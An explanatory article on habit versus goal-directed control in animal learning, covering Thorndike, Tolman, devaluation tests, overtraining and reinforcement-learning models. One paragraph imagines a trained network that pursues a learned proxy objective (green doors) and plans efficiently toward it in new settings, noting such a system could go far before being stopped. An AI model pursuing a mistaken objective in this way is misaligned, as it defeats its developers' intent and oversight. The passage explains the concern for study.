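# Habitual and goal-directed control in animal learning, and what it suggests about how training shapes planning

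## Habits, goal-directed actions and the ideas behind them

Animals, including humans, can act out of habit or in pursuit of a goal. A goal-directed action depends on the animal knowing what the action produces and currently wanting it. A habit is behaviour that a situation triggers and that continues even if the animal no longer wants the outcome. Psychologists have studied both mostly in rats pressing levers, and have often reported that long practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. Researchers still disagree about when this happens and what computation underlies it.

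In *The Principles of Psychology*, the American psychologist William James (1890) described absent-minded people who went to their bedroom to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another and finally got into bed. They still meant to go to dinner, but their first few movements were the same ones they made at bedtime. James argued that a beginner has to choose and check each movement before going on to the next. After enough repetition, the sensation of finishing one movement triggers the next, and the person's intention only starts the sequence.

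Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, looked for the same effect. They gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn, either an hour old or a week old, showed them fifteen minutes of film trailers and weighed what was left. On average, people disliked the stale popcorn, and those who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate much less of it than of the fresh. Those who usually did ate about 63% of the box, fresh or stale. They did eat somewhat less when it was stale, by roughly a third of the drop among the others, but the study was too small to tell that difference from chance. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 60 people watching music videos in a meeting room, even the habitual cinema eaters ate less of the stale popcorn. They also ate less of it in a second cinema experiment when they had to use their non-dominant hand. The results are better evidence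 that a familiar setting weakens the influence of taste than that it eliminates that influence.

### Thorndike's law of effect

The first influential scientific account of learning, Edward Thorndike's law of effect, left purpose out of what an animal learns. Thorndike was an American psychologist who studied how cats escape from boxes. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), he proposed that when an animal makes several responses in one situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation", and so more likely when the situation returns. Discomfort weakens the connection. He defined a satisfying state of affairs by the animal's behavior, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep.

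In this account, the food serves only to strengthen a link between a situation and a movement, which psychologists call a stimulus-response association. The cat learns something like "in this box, turn the button", and the link includes no information about the food.

Such a mechanism requires satisfaction to come soon after the response. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after the cat turns the button. The cat would learn the first box fastest and would almost certainly never learn the last.

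He added a law of exercise, under which a connection also grows stronger the more often the animal makes it. A response that brings little satisfaction may therefore, if the animal makes it often enough, become more strongly connected to the situation than a more satisfying response that it rarely makes. So the idea that repetition alone might fix behaviour, regardless of what the behaviour earns, was present from the start.

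Thorndike claimed that these laws account for all learning. He rejected the view that the idea of an act's result could cause the act. The American psychologists Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence later tried to turn this tradition into an exact science. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024) describes their aim as predicting the probability of each response on each trial from quantities such as "habit strength", their name for the strength of the stimulus-response bond.

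### Tolman's maps and latent learning

Edward Tolman thought that this left out most of what a rat in a maze knows. In his view, which Dolan and Dayan (2013) review in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, the rat learns what leads to what, building a map of its surroundings that it uses when it has a reason to. Both sides agreed that rats make fewer errors with practice, so to tell the theories apart, researchers had to find learning that took place without reward.

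In 1930, Tolman and his colleague Charles Honzik ran rats through a maze once a day. One group found food in the goal box every day and another never did. A third group found none for ten days, then found food every day from day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook account of the data, the third group did as well on day 12, after a single rewarded run, as the rats that had found food from the beginning. Tolman called what those rats had learned in the first ten days latent learning, meaning learning that does not yet show in behaviour. As Ormrod (2008) explains, the theoretical claim is that reward affects whether an animal uses what it has learned rather than whether it learns.

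The rats' sudden improvement once food appeared makes much more sense if they already knew the way and now had a use for it. A defender of the law of effect could point out that the rats that never found food also improved somewhat, so perhaps reaching the end of the maze was mildly satisfying and had been strengthening the right turns all along. But that would predict slow further progress once food appeared, because one meal should add only one meal's worth of strength to the bonds, which is too little to close overnight a gap that ten days of feeding had opened.

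Tolman and his followers also noticed that rats often stop at a choice point and look back and forth. Rats that did this more learned better, and all of them did it less as training went on. Dolan and Dayan report that researchers interpreted the decline as a shift from searching a map to a more automatic form of control. This was an early version of the claim that practice turns deliberate action into habit, although a rat might equally stop looking around because it has become sure which way to go.

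Maze experiments are hard to interpret, partly because experimenters cannot easily control what a moving rat sees. Dolan and Dayan point out that navigation may rely on specialized mechanisms for geometry. A rat may also simply approach cues that have appeared with food, whether or not doing so brings the food. For these reasons, later researchers tested rats with levers instead of mazes.

### Levers, outcomes and schedules

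If a rat has formed a stimulus-response association, the sight of a lever triggers pressing. If it has formed a response-outcome association, it has learned that pressing produces an outcome, such as a sugar pellet, but this knowledge alone does not make it press. According to Dolan and Dayan, a goal-directed action must reflect knowledge of its outcome, and the animal must want that outcome at the moment of choice.

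They describe an older experiment which shows that a rat may know details of an outcome that it has no present use for. Two groups of thirsty rats learned to press a lever, one for plain water and the other for a salt solution. Neither group was short of salt, so the liquid was just something to drink. The experimenters then deprived the rats of salt and let them press again, but the lever no longer delivered any liquid. The rats that had once earned the salt solution pressed more. A simple link from lever to pressing could not have produced this difference, because it holds no record of what the liquid contained.

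The design requires that the lever deliver nothing during the test. Psychologists call withholding reward extinction, and they use an extinction test so that the animal can learn nothing new about the action's result. If the lever had still delivered salt solution, the salt-starved rats might have pressed harder simply because each taste rewarded them more than before. Without the solution, any extra pressing must depend on what they had learned earlier. The standard test for habit, in which the experimenter makes a reward unwanted after training, also withholds the reward during testing for this reason.

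The reward schedule also affects whether lever pressing becomes a habit. A ratio schedule makes reward depend on the number of responses, for instance by rewarding every tenth press, or every tenth on average. An interval schedule rewards the first response after some time has passed. On a ratio of ten, a rat that presses once a second gets six pellets a minute, and one that presses twice as fast gets twelve. On an interval of thirty seconds, both rats get about two. A rat on a ratio schedule therefore gets constant evidence that its pressing controls the food, while a rat on an interval schedule can press faster or slower with almost no change in how much it gets. Dolan and Dayan list long training on interval schedules, with one action and one kind of reward, among the conditions that favour habit.

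### States, values and predictions

Psychologists argued about maps and bonds for decades without a precise way to say what either would compute. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward, provided one. A small maze illustrates its terms. An agent stands at a junction where the left alley leads to ten pellets and the right alley to four. The junction and the alleys are states, and turning left or right is an action. The reward is the number the agent receives after an action, here ten or four at the end of an alley and zero at the junction. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state.

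The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), sets how much less. With γ at 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. The left alley is worth 10. At the junction, one step earlier, turning left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning right is worth 3.6. The junction's value depends on the policy. It is worth 9 to an agent that always turns left and 6.3 to one that tosses a coin.

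An agent that starts out ignorant can learn these numbers by temporal-difference learning. After each step it compares its stored value for the state it has just left with the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it has reached:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the stored value of the old state, V(s′) that of the new one, r the reward and δ the prediction error. The agent then moves V(s) some fraction of the way towards the better estimate. Suppose the fraction is a half, all values start at zero and the agent keeps turning left. On the first run the value of the alley rises from 0 to 5. The junction stays at 0, because the alley's value was still 0 when the agent entered it. On the second run the agent steps from the junction into an alley that it now values at 5, so the junction rises to 2.25, and the alley then rises to 7.5. With more runs the junction settles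 at 9 and the alley at 10. Value spreads backwards from the food. This lets the method handle the delay in Thorndike's slowest box, because a prediction that has just improved can substitute for a reward that is still far off.

Once the agent has these numbers, called cached values, it can choose by looking them up. This is model-free control, or choosing by stored values or response strengths without predicting specific consequences. Model-based control instead works out consequences from a learned model of the environment. A model-based agent stores the facts that left leads to the left alley and that the left alley leads to ten pellets, and it calculates the value of going left when it has to choose.

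The two agents behave alike while the maze stays the same. They differ if the left-hand pellets become worthless and both agents learn this outside the maze. The model-based agent now calculates a value of 0 for turning left, compares it with 3.6 for turning right, and turns right on its next visit. The model-free agent still has a stored value of 9 for turning left. Learning at the same rate as before, it turns left four more times before that value drops below 3.6.

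The idea that habits are model-free control and goal-directed actions are model-based control is a hypothesis, and either half could be wrong. Dolan and Dayan connect the pairs this way, and much of the field has followed. Habit and goal-directed action are defined by what behaviour responds to, whereas "model-based" and "model-free" describe how a system arrives at a choice. Behaviour that ignores a change in the reward might come from cached values, but it might also come from a Thorndike-style bond that stores no value, or from a planner whose model is out of date. Temporal-difference learning also has no counterpart to the law of exercise, since repeating an action does not change its value once the prediction is correct.

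### From fixed reactions to general planning

Two categories are probably too few. Dolan and Dayan call reflective and reflexive choice the ends of what is likely to be a spectrum, and *Bad habits–good goals?*, a 2024 meta-analysis of research on habit and alcoholism, places any single response on a continuum between the two. At one end is the fixed reaction, such as a blink at a puff of air, which does not depend on its consequences. Next is the learned stimulus-response bond, which past rewards have shaped but which contains no record of them. Cached values summarize past rewards as a single number, without specifying what the reward was. Further along are successor representations, which are stored predictions of which states will follow. They let an agent adjust to some changes at once but not to others. Then comes search through a model, which may be a few steps deep or many. The far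 end would be general planning, in which a system can work out a route to a goal it has never pursued before.

Moving along this range toward planning adds flexibility but requires more computation. Looking ten steps ahead with two options at each step means comparing 1,024 paths, and looking twenty steps ahead means comparing more than a million. A system's position on the range is also distinct from its intelligence and the breadth of its abilities. For example, a chess program that searches millions of positions plans deeply but can only play chess.

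AI researchers ask which way training moves a system along this range because the answer may affect what the system does outside its training conditions. For example, an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training, could learn to run a maze where the food is always behind a green door on the left. It might store the response "turn left", or it might represent green doors as an objective and search internally for a route to one. Either network would perform perfectly in training. If the food and the green door were then moved to different places, the first network would turn left out of habit, while the second might find an efficient path through unfamiliar corridors to a green door with no food behind it. The second kind of error worries people more because a system that plans well towards the wrong objective can get a long way before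 anything stops it. Training pressure, the tendency of a learning process to favour one way of producing behaviour over another, would decide which of the two networks a developer ends up with.

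## How outcome devaluation separates actions from habits

Experimenters usually use outcome devaluation to tell a habit from a goal-directed action. After training, they make the food reward unwanted and then test whether the animal still works for it.

### The steps of the test

Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for a food such as sucrose pellets. The experimenter then lets them eat pellets without the lever and injects them with lithium chloride, which makes them feel sick. After a few pairings, they stop eating the pellets. The lever must be absent at this stage because a rat that fell ill after pressing might learn to avoid pressing even if it did not know what pressing produced.

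Illness might also make rats sluggish or wary in general, so a control group has to be ill just as often. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a design in which a paired group gets lithium chloride after eating pellets. An unpaired group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days, so only the paired rats have a reason to dislike the pellets.

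The rats then go back to the lever for an extinction test, in which pressing delivers no pellets. If pellets still arrived, their bad taste would reduce pressing even if it were purely a habit, as Nelson (2006) points out in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. If the paired rats press less than the unpaired ones in this test, they have combined two facts they learned at different times, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. If both groups press equally, researchers usually conclude that the pressing is a habit.

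That conclusion requires proof that the paired rats reject the food. Many experimenters let pressing earn pellets again in a later session and check that the paired rats soon stop. Others offer the food in a dish and weigh what the rats eat.

The alternative to poisoning is to let the animal eat its fill of a food. A rat that has just had an hour of free access to one food wants less of it but will still work for others. Control animals fill up on a different food, so both groups are equally full. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* used a typical version. Mice ate either the pellets they had worked for or ordinary grain for an hour, then spent five minutes with a lever that delivered nothing. The next day they swapped foods, which let the researchers compare each mouse with itself. Lithium chloride rarely allows this comparison, because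 the aversion it causes lasts.

### A null result and a positive one

Christopher Adams, a psychologist at Cambridge, ran the lithium test in 1980 and found no effect. As Nelson describes the study, the rats trained for five days. In the first session every press earned a pellet, and in the next four half-hour sessions pellets came on an interval schedule averaging sixty seconds. In extinction, the rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as the controls, as Thorndike's theory predicted. They pressed less once the pellets returned, which showed that they did dislike them.

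The next year, Adams and Dickinson (1981) got the opposite result in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Their hungry rats earned one food by pressing and received another free, on separate days in the first experiment and within the same sessions in the second. According to Nelson, the rats earned fifty rewards at one per press and fifty more at an average of one per nine presses, or about 500 presses in total. Adams and Dickinson then used illness to make one group dislike the earned food and the other dislike the free food. In extinction, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the other group.

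This comparison is stronger than one with an unpaired group because all the rats had been ill after eating and now disliked a food they had eaten in the box. If unpleasant associations with the box were reducing the pressing, they should have reduced it in both groups. The groups differed in whether the lever had produced the disliked food. Rats with an aversion to the lever's food still pressed, but at a reduced rate, so part of their behaviour may already have been habitual.

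Several things had changed between the two studies, but the reward schedule is the most likely reason for the different results. At about a pellet a minute, Adams's four interval sessions would have yielded roughly 120 pellets, not far above the 100 that the 1981 rats earned. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared the schedules directly in 1983. Nelson reports that after only two sessions of thirty rewards each, rats on ratio schedules were sensitive to devaluation and rats on interval schedules were not. Longer training can also reduce sensitivity, so both the schedule and the amount of training may have contributed to the 1980 result.

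### Incentive learning

A rat that knows the lever brings a food can still press for it after being ill from eating that food, because it may not yet have discovered that the food now tastes bad.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe a 1991 experiment by Balleine and Dickinson. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session. The experimenters then injected them with lithium chloride, either immediately, which produces an aversion to the solution, or after a delay, which does not. Before the extinction test, some rats drank the sugar solution again and others drank only water. Only the rats that had fallen ill straight after the sugar and had since tasted it again pressed less. If the illness had simply taught the rats that sugar predicts sickness, they should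 not have needed the second taste. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that an animal has to experience an outcome's new value before its actions change, a process they call incentive learning.

Thirst works similarly. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained rats that were not short of water to press a lever for a sweet or starchy drink, then made half of them thirsty. In extinction, the thirsty rats pressed more only if they had previously had the drink while thirsty. Once the lever delivered the drink again, thirsty rats pressed more regardless of that experience. Thirst had made the drink more rewarding for all of them, but those without the experience had not known this in advance. In another experiment with two levers and two drinks, rats favoured the lever for the drink they had tasted while thirsty, so the experience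 had changed the value of that particular drink.

Robert Rescorla, an American psychologist, found an exception. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After a single illness followed one of the foods, they performed the action for that food less, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues noticed that their rats had to push open a panel to reach the food after pressing, whereas Rescorla's could go straight to it. Perhaps actions that lead directly to food can change without a second taste.

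To find out, they made thirsty rats press a lever and then pull a chain, or do the reverse, for sugar solution. A single illness straight after the session reduced the second action the next day but not the first. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again after the illness reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues argue that cues close to the food attract or repel an animal directly, while actions further away depend on the food's value as the animal has experienced it. Their results fit that account well, but they also mean that a small detail such as a panel can change the outcome of a devaluation test.

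Salt hunger may be one of the exceptions. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, contrasts the lever studies with an experiment in which rats had learned that a stick came with a spray of salt water. When they later needed salt, they ran straight to the stick and gnawed it. An animal can approach a cue in this way without choosing the action for its result. The salt-deprived rats described earlier also pressed more without having tasted the solution while deprived, perhaps because the box had come to predict salt.

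Incentive learning can make the devaluation test misleading. Goal-directed rats may keep pressing, and so appear habitual, if the food has been paired with illness only once and they have not tasted it since. Repeated pairings avoid this because, from the second pairing onwards, the rat tastes the food after having been ill. Feeding to satiety also avoids it, because the rat tastes the food as it becomes full.

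### An invented example

Suppose three laboratories each test eight unpaired and eight paired rats, and pressing rates within each group have a standard deviation of two presses a minute. All the figures here are invented. The index is the difference between the two groups' rates divided by their sum, a measure that *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* used to compare a lever for a valued food with a lever for a devalued one. It is 0 if the rates are equal and 1 if the animals stop pressing for the devalued food.

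| Result | Unpaired, presses per minute | Paired, presses per minute | Difference (95% interval) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10 | 4 | 6.0 (3.9 to 8.1) | 0.43 |
| Insensitive | 10 | 9.8 | 0.2 (−1.9 to 2.3) | 0.01 |
| Ambiguous | 10 | 8 | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.1) | 0.11 |

The first laboratory has good evidence of goal-directed action. The second can rule out a drop in pressing of more than about a quarter. If its paired rats stop pressing when the pellets return, habit is a reasonable conclusion. If they keep pressing eleven times a minute and eat the pellets, the lithium failed to put them off the pellets, and the experiment can't show whether the pressing was a habit.

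The third laboratory's difference just misses statistical significance, but the best estimate is still a drop of a fifth, and the data are compatible with a drop of two-fifths. A researcher who counted every non-significant result as a habit would put these rats with the second group. Yet if devaluation truly reduced pressing by two presses a minute, experiments of this size would still fail to find a significant difference about half the time.

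### Contingency degradation

Devaluation changes whether the animal wants the outcome. A second test, contingency degradation, leaves the outcome's value unchanged but changes what the action causes.

*Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure:

ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|not A)

P(O|A) is the probability of the outcome after the action, and P(O|not A) is its probability without the action. Suppose a pellet has a 5% chance of arriving in a second with a press and no chance in a second without one. ΔP is then 0.05. If the experimenter adds free pellets so that a second without a press also has a 5% chance, ΔP falls to zero. Pressing is now pointless, so a rat that tracks what its pressing causes should slow down. A stimulus-response habit should persist, because food still follows presses as often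 as before. An omission schedule makes ΔP negative, because food comes when the rat holds back and each press delays or cancels it.

Free food also fills the rat up and gives it a reason to wait by the food tray. Experimenters can control for this by training two actions, each with its own reward, and degrading the link between only one action and its reward. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* used this design with normal rats and with rats given a drug to silence a pathway between the thalamus and the cortex. While food was arriving, both groups cut back on the degraded action. In a later extinction test, the normal rats still favoured the other action, but the drugged rats did not. Rats can evidently adjust to the food they are getting without being able to use what they have learned once the food stops. Contingency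 degradation experiments therefore need an extinction test as much as devaluation experiments do.

### Inferring a habit from no effect

Devaluation can give positive evidence that an action is goal-directed. Researchers infer habit when devaluation has no effect, but a lack of effect can have many other causes. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, for instance, compared paired and unpaired lithium treatment in three groups of rats trained to seek alcohol and found no significant differences, with p-values of 0.35, 0.85 and 0.66. A p-value of 0.35 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about a third of the time. It does not rule out a real effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

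Devaluation can also succeed on average but fail in particular individuals. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) make this objection to studies of people, whose supposed habits are disputed. A participant who still likes the food after eating a bowl of it has a reason to keep working for it. Others may want to save the food for later or score well in the experiment, or may press a key because they are bored. All of these people would have a goal that devaluation did not remove.

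An animal may also ignore devaluation because it has not yet learned what its action produces. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) trained rats on an interval schedule for two, eight or sixteen days. Only the eight-day group pressed less after eating its fill of the reward. Habit is a plausible explanation for the sixteen-day group's behavior, but a poor one for the two-day group's, since those rats had barely begun training.

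Designs with two outcomes answer some of these objections. If a rat earns pellets with one lever and sugar with the other, and presses less only for the food it has just eaten, neither general fullness nor lethargy can explain the difference. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats showed this selective drop even after repeated doses of cocaine. However, training rats this way may prevent habits from forming. Nelson reports that Dickinson and colleagues argued that training with several actions and rewards preserves the animal's experience that its responding affects how much food it gets, and so keeps its behaviour goal-directed.

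Researchers can also check whether devaluation worked in individual animals. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, each rat had ten minutes with both foods after the extinction test, and the researchers measured how much of each it ate. Researchers can also look for signs of rejection during the test itself. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion pressed the lever as much as controls but visited the food tray less, which suggests that the lithium had worked. This second check is limited, because Balleine and colleagues found that an aversion reduces tray visits even in rats that have not tasted the food again. Those rats might still lack the incentive learning that would change their lever pressing.

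Some researchers also look for positive evidence of habit. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press a different lever for each of two stimuli. In extinction, rats with an aversion to the pellets chose the correct lever as reliably as the controls and pressed it as much, then pressed less than the controls when the pellets returned. The stimuli clearly controlled their pressing, so they weren't just passing the time. But a goal-directed rat could also use a stimulus to work out which lever will be rewarded, so choosing the correct lever is evidence of habit only in combination with the insensitivity to devaluation.

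A null result is most convincing when the same devaluation changes behaviour in a comparison group. In the 1983 experiment, the rats on ratio schedules pressed less after the lithium treatment, which makes it harder to attribute the lack of effect in the rats on interval schedules to an ineffective treatment. Even then, the researchers have to show that the drops in the two groups differ. A significant drop in one group and a non-significant drop in the other do not show this, since two nearly equal drops can fall on either side of the significance threshold.

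## What extended training does to rats and mice

Christopher Adams found no effect of devaluation in a 1980 experiment, and in 1982 he varied how long his rats trained. Hungry rats pressed a lever for sucrose pellets on a ratio schedule. Some trained for 100 rewarded presses and others for 500. Adams then paired the pellets with lithium chloride and tested the rats in extinction. According to *Investigating habits*, a review of research methods, animals that had not trained far beyond learning the task pressed less once they disliked the food. The rats with 500 rewarded presses did not. Overtraining, or training well after an animal has learned the behaviour, seemed to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

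Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported the opposite in 1985. They trained rats extensively on two actions, each of which earned a different food. When they then devalued one food, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many other devaluation studies in which actions did not become habitual even after long training.

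Adams's rats had one action and one food, whereas Colwill and Rescorla's had two of each. In 2010, Kosaki and Dickinson tested whether this mattered. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues, 2025) describes their experiment. One group of rats could press either of two levers, each delivering a different food on an interval schedule averaging sixty seconds. The other group had one lever that delivered one food, and received the second food free. After long training, the rats with two levers were still goal-directed, and those with one lever were not. The second lever probably made the difference, because both groups ate both foods and so variety in the diet cannot explain it.

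Whether two levers produce different foods may also matter. In an earlier experiment by Peter Holland, which Hu and colleagues discuss, long training with two levers preserved sensitivity to devaluation only if the foods were different. A rat that gets the same pellet from both levers has less reason to remember which lever produced it.

Extra practice can fail to produce a habit in other tasks too. In preliminary work for *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, researchers taught rats to perform sequences of actions for food, then increased some rats' training from one session a day to two for ten days. Those rats still responded to devaluation.

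Long training can also make a rat's lever pressing look habitual when it is not. A rat trained while hungry may keep pressing at its old rate after it becomes less hungry, until it has tasted the food in that new state (the incentive learning described earlier). Rats that have eaten many pellets while hungry need more of this tasting before they slow down. The delay comes from the number of pellets eaten, not the number of presses. An experimenter who gave every rat the same brief taste could therefore see only the lightly trained rats slow down, and wrongly conclude that the others had formed a habit.

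### More training on an unchanged schedule

To isolate the effect of overtraining, an experimenter has to vary the amount of training while keeping the schedule the same. Researchers working with mice often vary the schedule instead, training one group on a ratio schedule to keep it goal-directed and another on an interval schedule to make it habitual. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, deliberately avoided this design. They put a lever within reach of each mouse's forelimbs and held its head still so that they could later film the same brain cells over many days.

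All the mice first earned a sip of chocolate or vanilla drink for every press, until they had pressed 50 times on two consecutive days. They spent one day on an interval schedule averaging fifteen seconds, then moved to one averaging thirty seconds. The limited-training group had two days on the thirty-second schedule and the overtrained group had seven. Each mouse then had two ten-minute extinction tests on different days, one after drinking its fill of the flavour it had worked for and one after drinking its fill of the other flavour.

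The mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned. The overtrained mice pressed about equally on the two test days, and the difference between the groups was far too large to be due to chance in a sample of 27. Manusky and colleagues also gave the mice an omission test, in which a drink arrived every twenty seconds but each press restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more and so received fewer drinks.

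This experiment varied the amount of training separately from the schedule, so it is better evidence for overtraining than a comparison of ratio-trained with interval-trained mice. But the extra five days were all on an interval schedule, so the result applies to more interval training. Mice that spent those days on a ratio schedule might have stayed goal-directed. The amounts of training were also modest. The mice took about five days on average to learn to press reliably, so the limited group trained for roughly eight days in all and the overtrained group for roughly thirteen.

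*Behavioral inflexibility through overtraining is mediated by reduced mGluR1/5 signaling capacity* (Paget-Blanc, Cavaccini and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in male mice that poked their noses into a hole for food. One group had short training and the other was overtrained, both on variable-interval schedules, in which the wait varies around an average. After short training, devaluation cut the mice's rate from 6.0 pokes a minute to 2.2. After overtraining, the rate was 4.1 when the food was still valued and 5.5 when it was not, a difference well within chance variation. In this study, the effect of devaluation also differed significantly between the groups.

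The omission test compared each group with itself. Short-trained mice poked 9.4 times a minute when poking earned food and 5.2 times when it prevented food. Overtrained mice hardly changed, from 10.8 to 10.4. Since the two groups had begun at similar rates, the overtrained mice were not persisting merely because practice had made them faster.

Studies without a short-trained group can't provide this kind of evidence. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, for example, twenty ordinary mice showed no significant drop in pressing after extended interval training, which the researchers called habitual control. The p-value was 0.17 and there were no lightly trained mice for comparison, so the result provides little evidence about whether the length of training was responsible.

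### When pressing harder brings more food

Anthony Dickinson, the Cambridge psychologist who had worked with Adams, offered an explanation in 1985. He proposed that an animal learns what its action achieves by noticing that food comes more often when it works faster. Its work rate and the food rate rise and fall together on a ratio schedule but barely do so on an interval schedule. In his theory, training length matters because a well-practised rat presses at a steady rate, so even on a ratio schedule its speed no longer varies enough for it to observe what difference speed makes.

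Perez and Dickinson, in *A theory of actions and habits*, made this into a mathematical model. The goal-directed part of the animal's tendency to press depends on the correlation between its rate of pressing and its rate of reward. Suppose the animal remembers several recent periods of time, with bᵢ presses and oᵢ rewards in each. The usual formula for a correlation is:

r = Σ(bᵢ − b̄)(oᵢ − ō) / √[Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² × Σ(oᵢ − ō)²]

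Here b̄ and ō are the average numbers of presses and rewards per period. The top line is positive if the rat got more food than average in the periods when it pressed more than average. If the number of presses or rewards is the same in every period, the rat has no correlation to detect. Some invented figures show how practice and choice would affect the correlation.

| Situation | Presses in four successive minutes | Pellets | Correlation |
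|---|---|---|---|
| New rat, one pellet per ten presses | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| New rat, thirty-second interval | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | None to detect |
| Practised rat, one pellet per ten presses | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | None to detect |
| Practised rat switching between this lever and another, thirty-second interval | 30, 0, 30, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1 |

The last row gives a reason for Kosaki and Dickinson's result. Whenever the rat switches to the other lever, it stops pressing the first and getting its food. So even after long practice, the rat keeps seeing evidence that pressing the first lever brings that food.

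The model's other part is habit strength, which grows when a reward closely follows a press. Perez and Dickinson add the two strengths together to get the total tendency to respond. If g is the goal-directed strength and h the habit strength, a simplified version of the learning rule for habit is:

Δh = α[λ − (g + h)]

Δh is the change in habit strength after a rewarded press, α is a learning rate and λ is the maximum strength the reward can support. The bracketed term is a prediction error, as in temporal-difference learning, but it compares the reward with the combined strength of both systems. While goal-directed strength is high, the error is small and the habit grows slowly. With λ at 1, α at 0.1, g at 0.6 and h at 0.2, a rewarded press adds 0.02 to the habit. If steady pressing then weakens the correlation and g falls to 0.1, the next rewarded press adds 0.07.

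Devaluation removes g, because the rat no longer wants what the action produces, but leaves h. Early in training, when g is 0.6 and h is 0.2, devaluation would cut the total from 0.8 to 0.2. Late in training, when g is 0.1 and h is 0.8, the total would fall only from 0.9 to 0.8. The model therefore predicts that sensitivity to devaluation declines gradually with training, and it can also explain why rats often press somewhat less for a devalued food without stopping.

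The best evidence for the theory is the difference between ratio and interval schedules. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found this difference in 1983 between groups that had earned the same number of rewards. Hu and colleagues note that interval schedules still tend to produce more habitual behaviour when experimenters match the two schedules for the amount of training or for the chance that a response is rewarded. *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice* extended the finding to mice. Over fourteen days, the researchers raised the average requirement from five presses to twenty for one group, and the average interval from fifteen seconds to sixty for the other. Only the mice trained on ratio schedules responded to devaluation.

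These results fit the theory, but they do not isolate the effect of the correlation, because ratio and interval schedules also differ in how fast animals press and in the delay between a typical press and food. The model's ability to reproduce the results is not decisive either, because Yamada and Toda (2023), in *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network*, reproduced the effects of training, schedule and choice with a model that has no separate habit system.

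Bouton noted in his 2021 review that surprisingly few experiments had tested whether habits form during long practice because the correlation between pressing and reward weakens. Garr, Bushra and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation* (2019). They trained rats on interval schedules, with a strong correlation for some and a weak one for others. In the first experiment, both groups were goal-directed. In the second, food was less frequent overall, and both groups appeared habitual. The strength of the correlation made no difference in either experiment, but the frequency of food apparently did.

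A defender of the theory could reply that the correlation a rat experiences depends on how much it remembers. If rats compare only the last minute or two, a correlation calculated over a whole session may not be the one that guides them. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test until somebody independently measures how far back this memory goes. The theory also has difficulty with the experiments by Hu and colleagues, in which rats had access to only one lever at a time, with a minute's break between levers, and remained goal-directed in most conditions. To explain this by correlation, one has to assume that the rats combined memories of separate periods, each several minutes long.

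### How soon the food follows a press

Garr and colleagues' results fit better with the simpler idea that rats learn what an action produces more easily when the food comes soon after the action. Psychologists call this closeness in time "contiguity".

On an interval schedule, food immediately follows the press that earns it, but most presses earn nothing, and the rat does not know in advance which one will work. If the rat presses steadily and each pellet becomes available exactly thirty seconds after the last, a press comes fifteen seconds before food on average. If a pellet is instead equally likely to become available at any moment, and the intervals still average thirty seconds, the average delay from press to food is thirty seconds, because more of the presses fall within long intervals than within short ones.

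This matches the results of Garr and colleagues' fourth experiment, in which goal-directed control was stronger and appeared sooner on fixed intervals than on random ones. Rats on fixed intervals also tend to wait and then press rapidly as the pellet becomes due, which would bring their presses even closer in time to the food.

Urcelay and Jonkman manipulated the delay directly in *Delayed Rewards Facilitate Habit Formation* (2019). Rats that received food immediately after pressing became goal-directed, whereas rats that had to wait for the food were insensitive to its devaluation. The delay may have promoted habit formation, as the title says, or it may have made it harder for the rats to learn that pressing causes the food at all. A rat that has not learned this may press because it associates the lever and the box with eating, and it would fail the devaluation test for the same reason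 as a rat that has just begun training.

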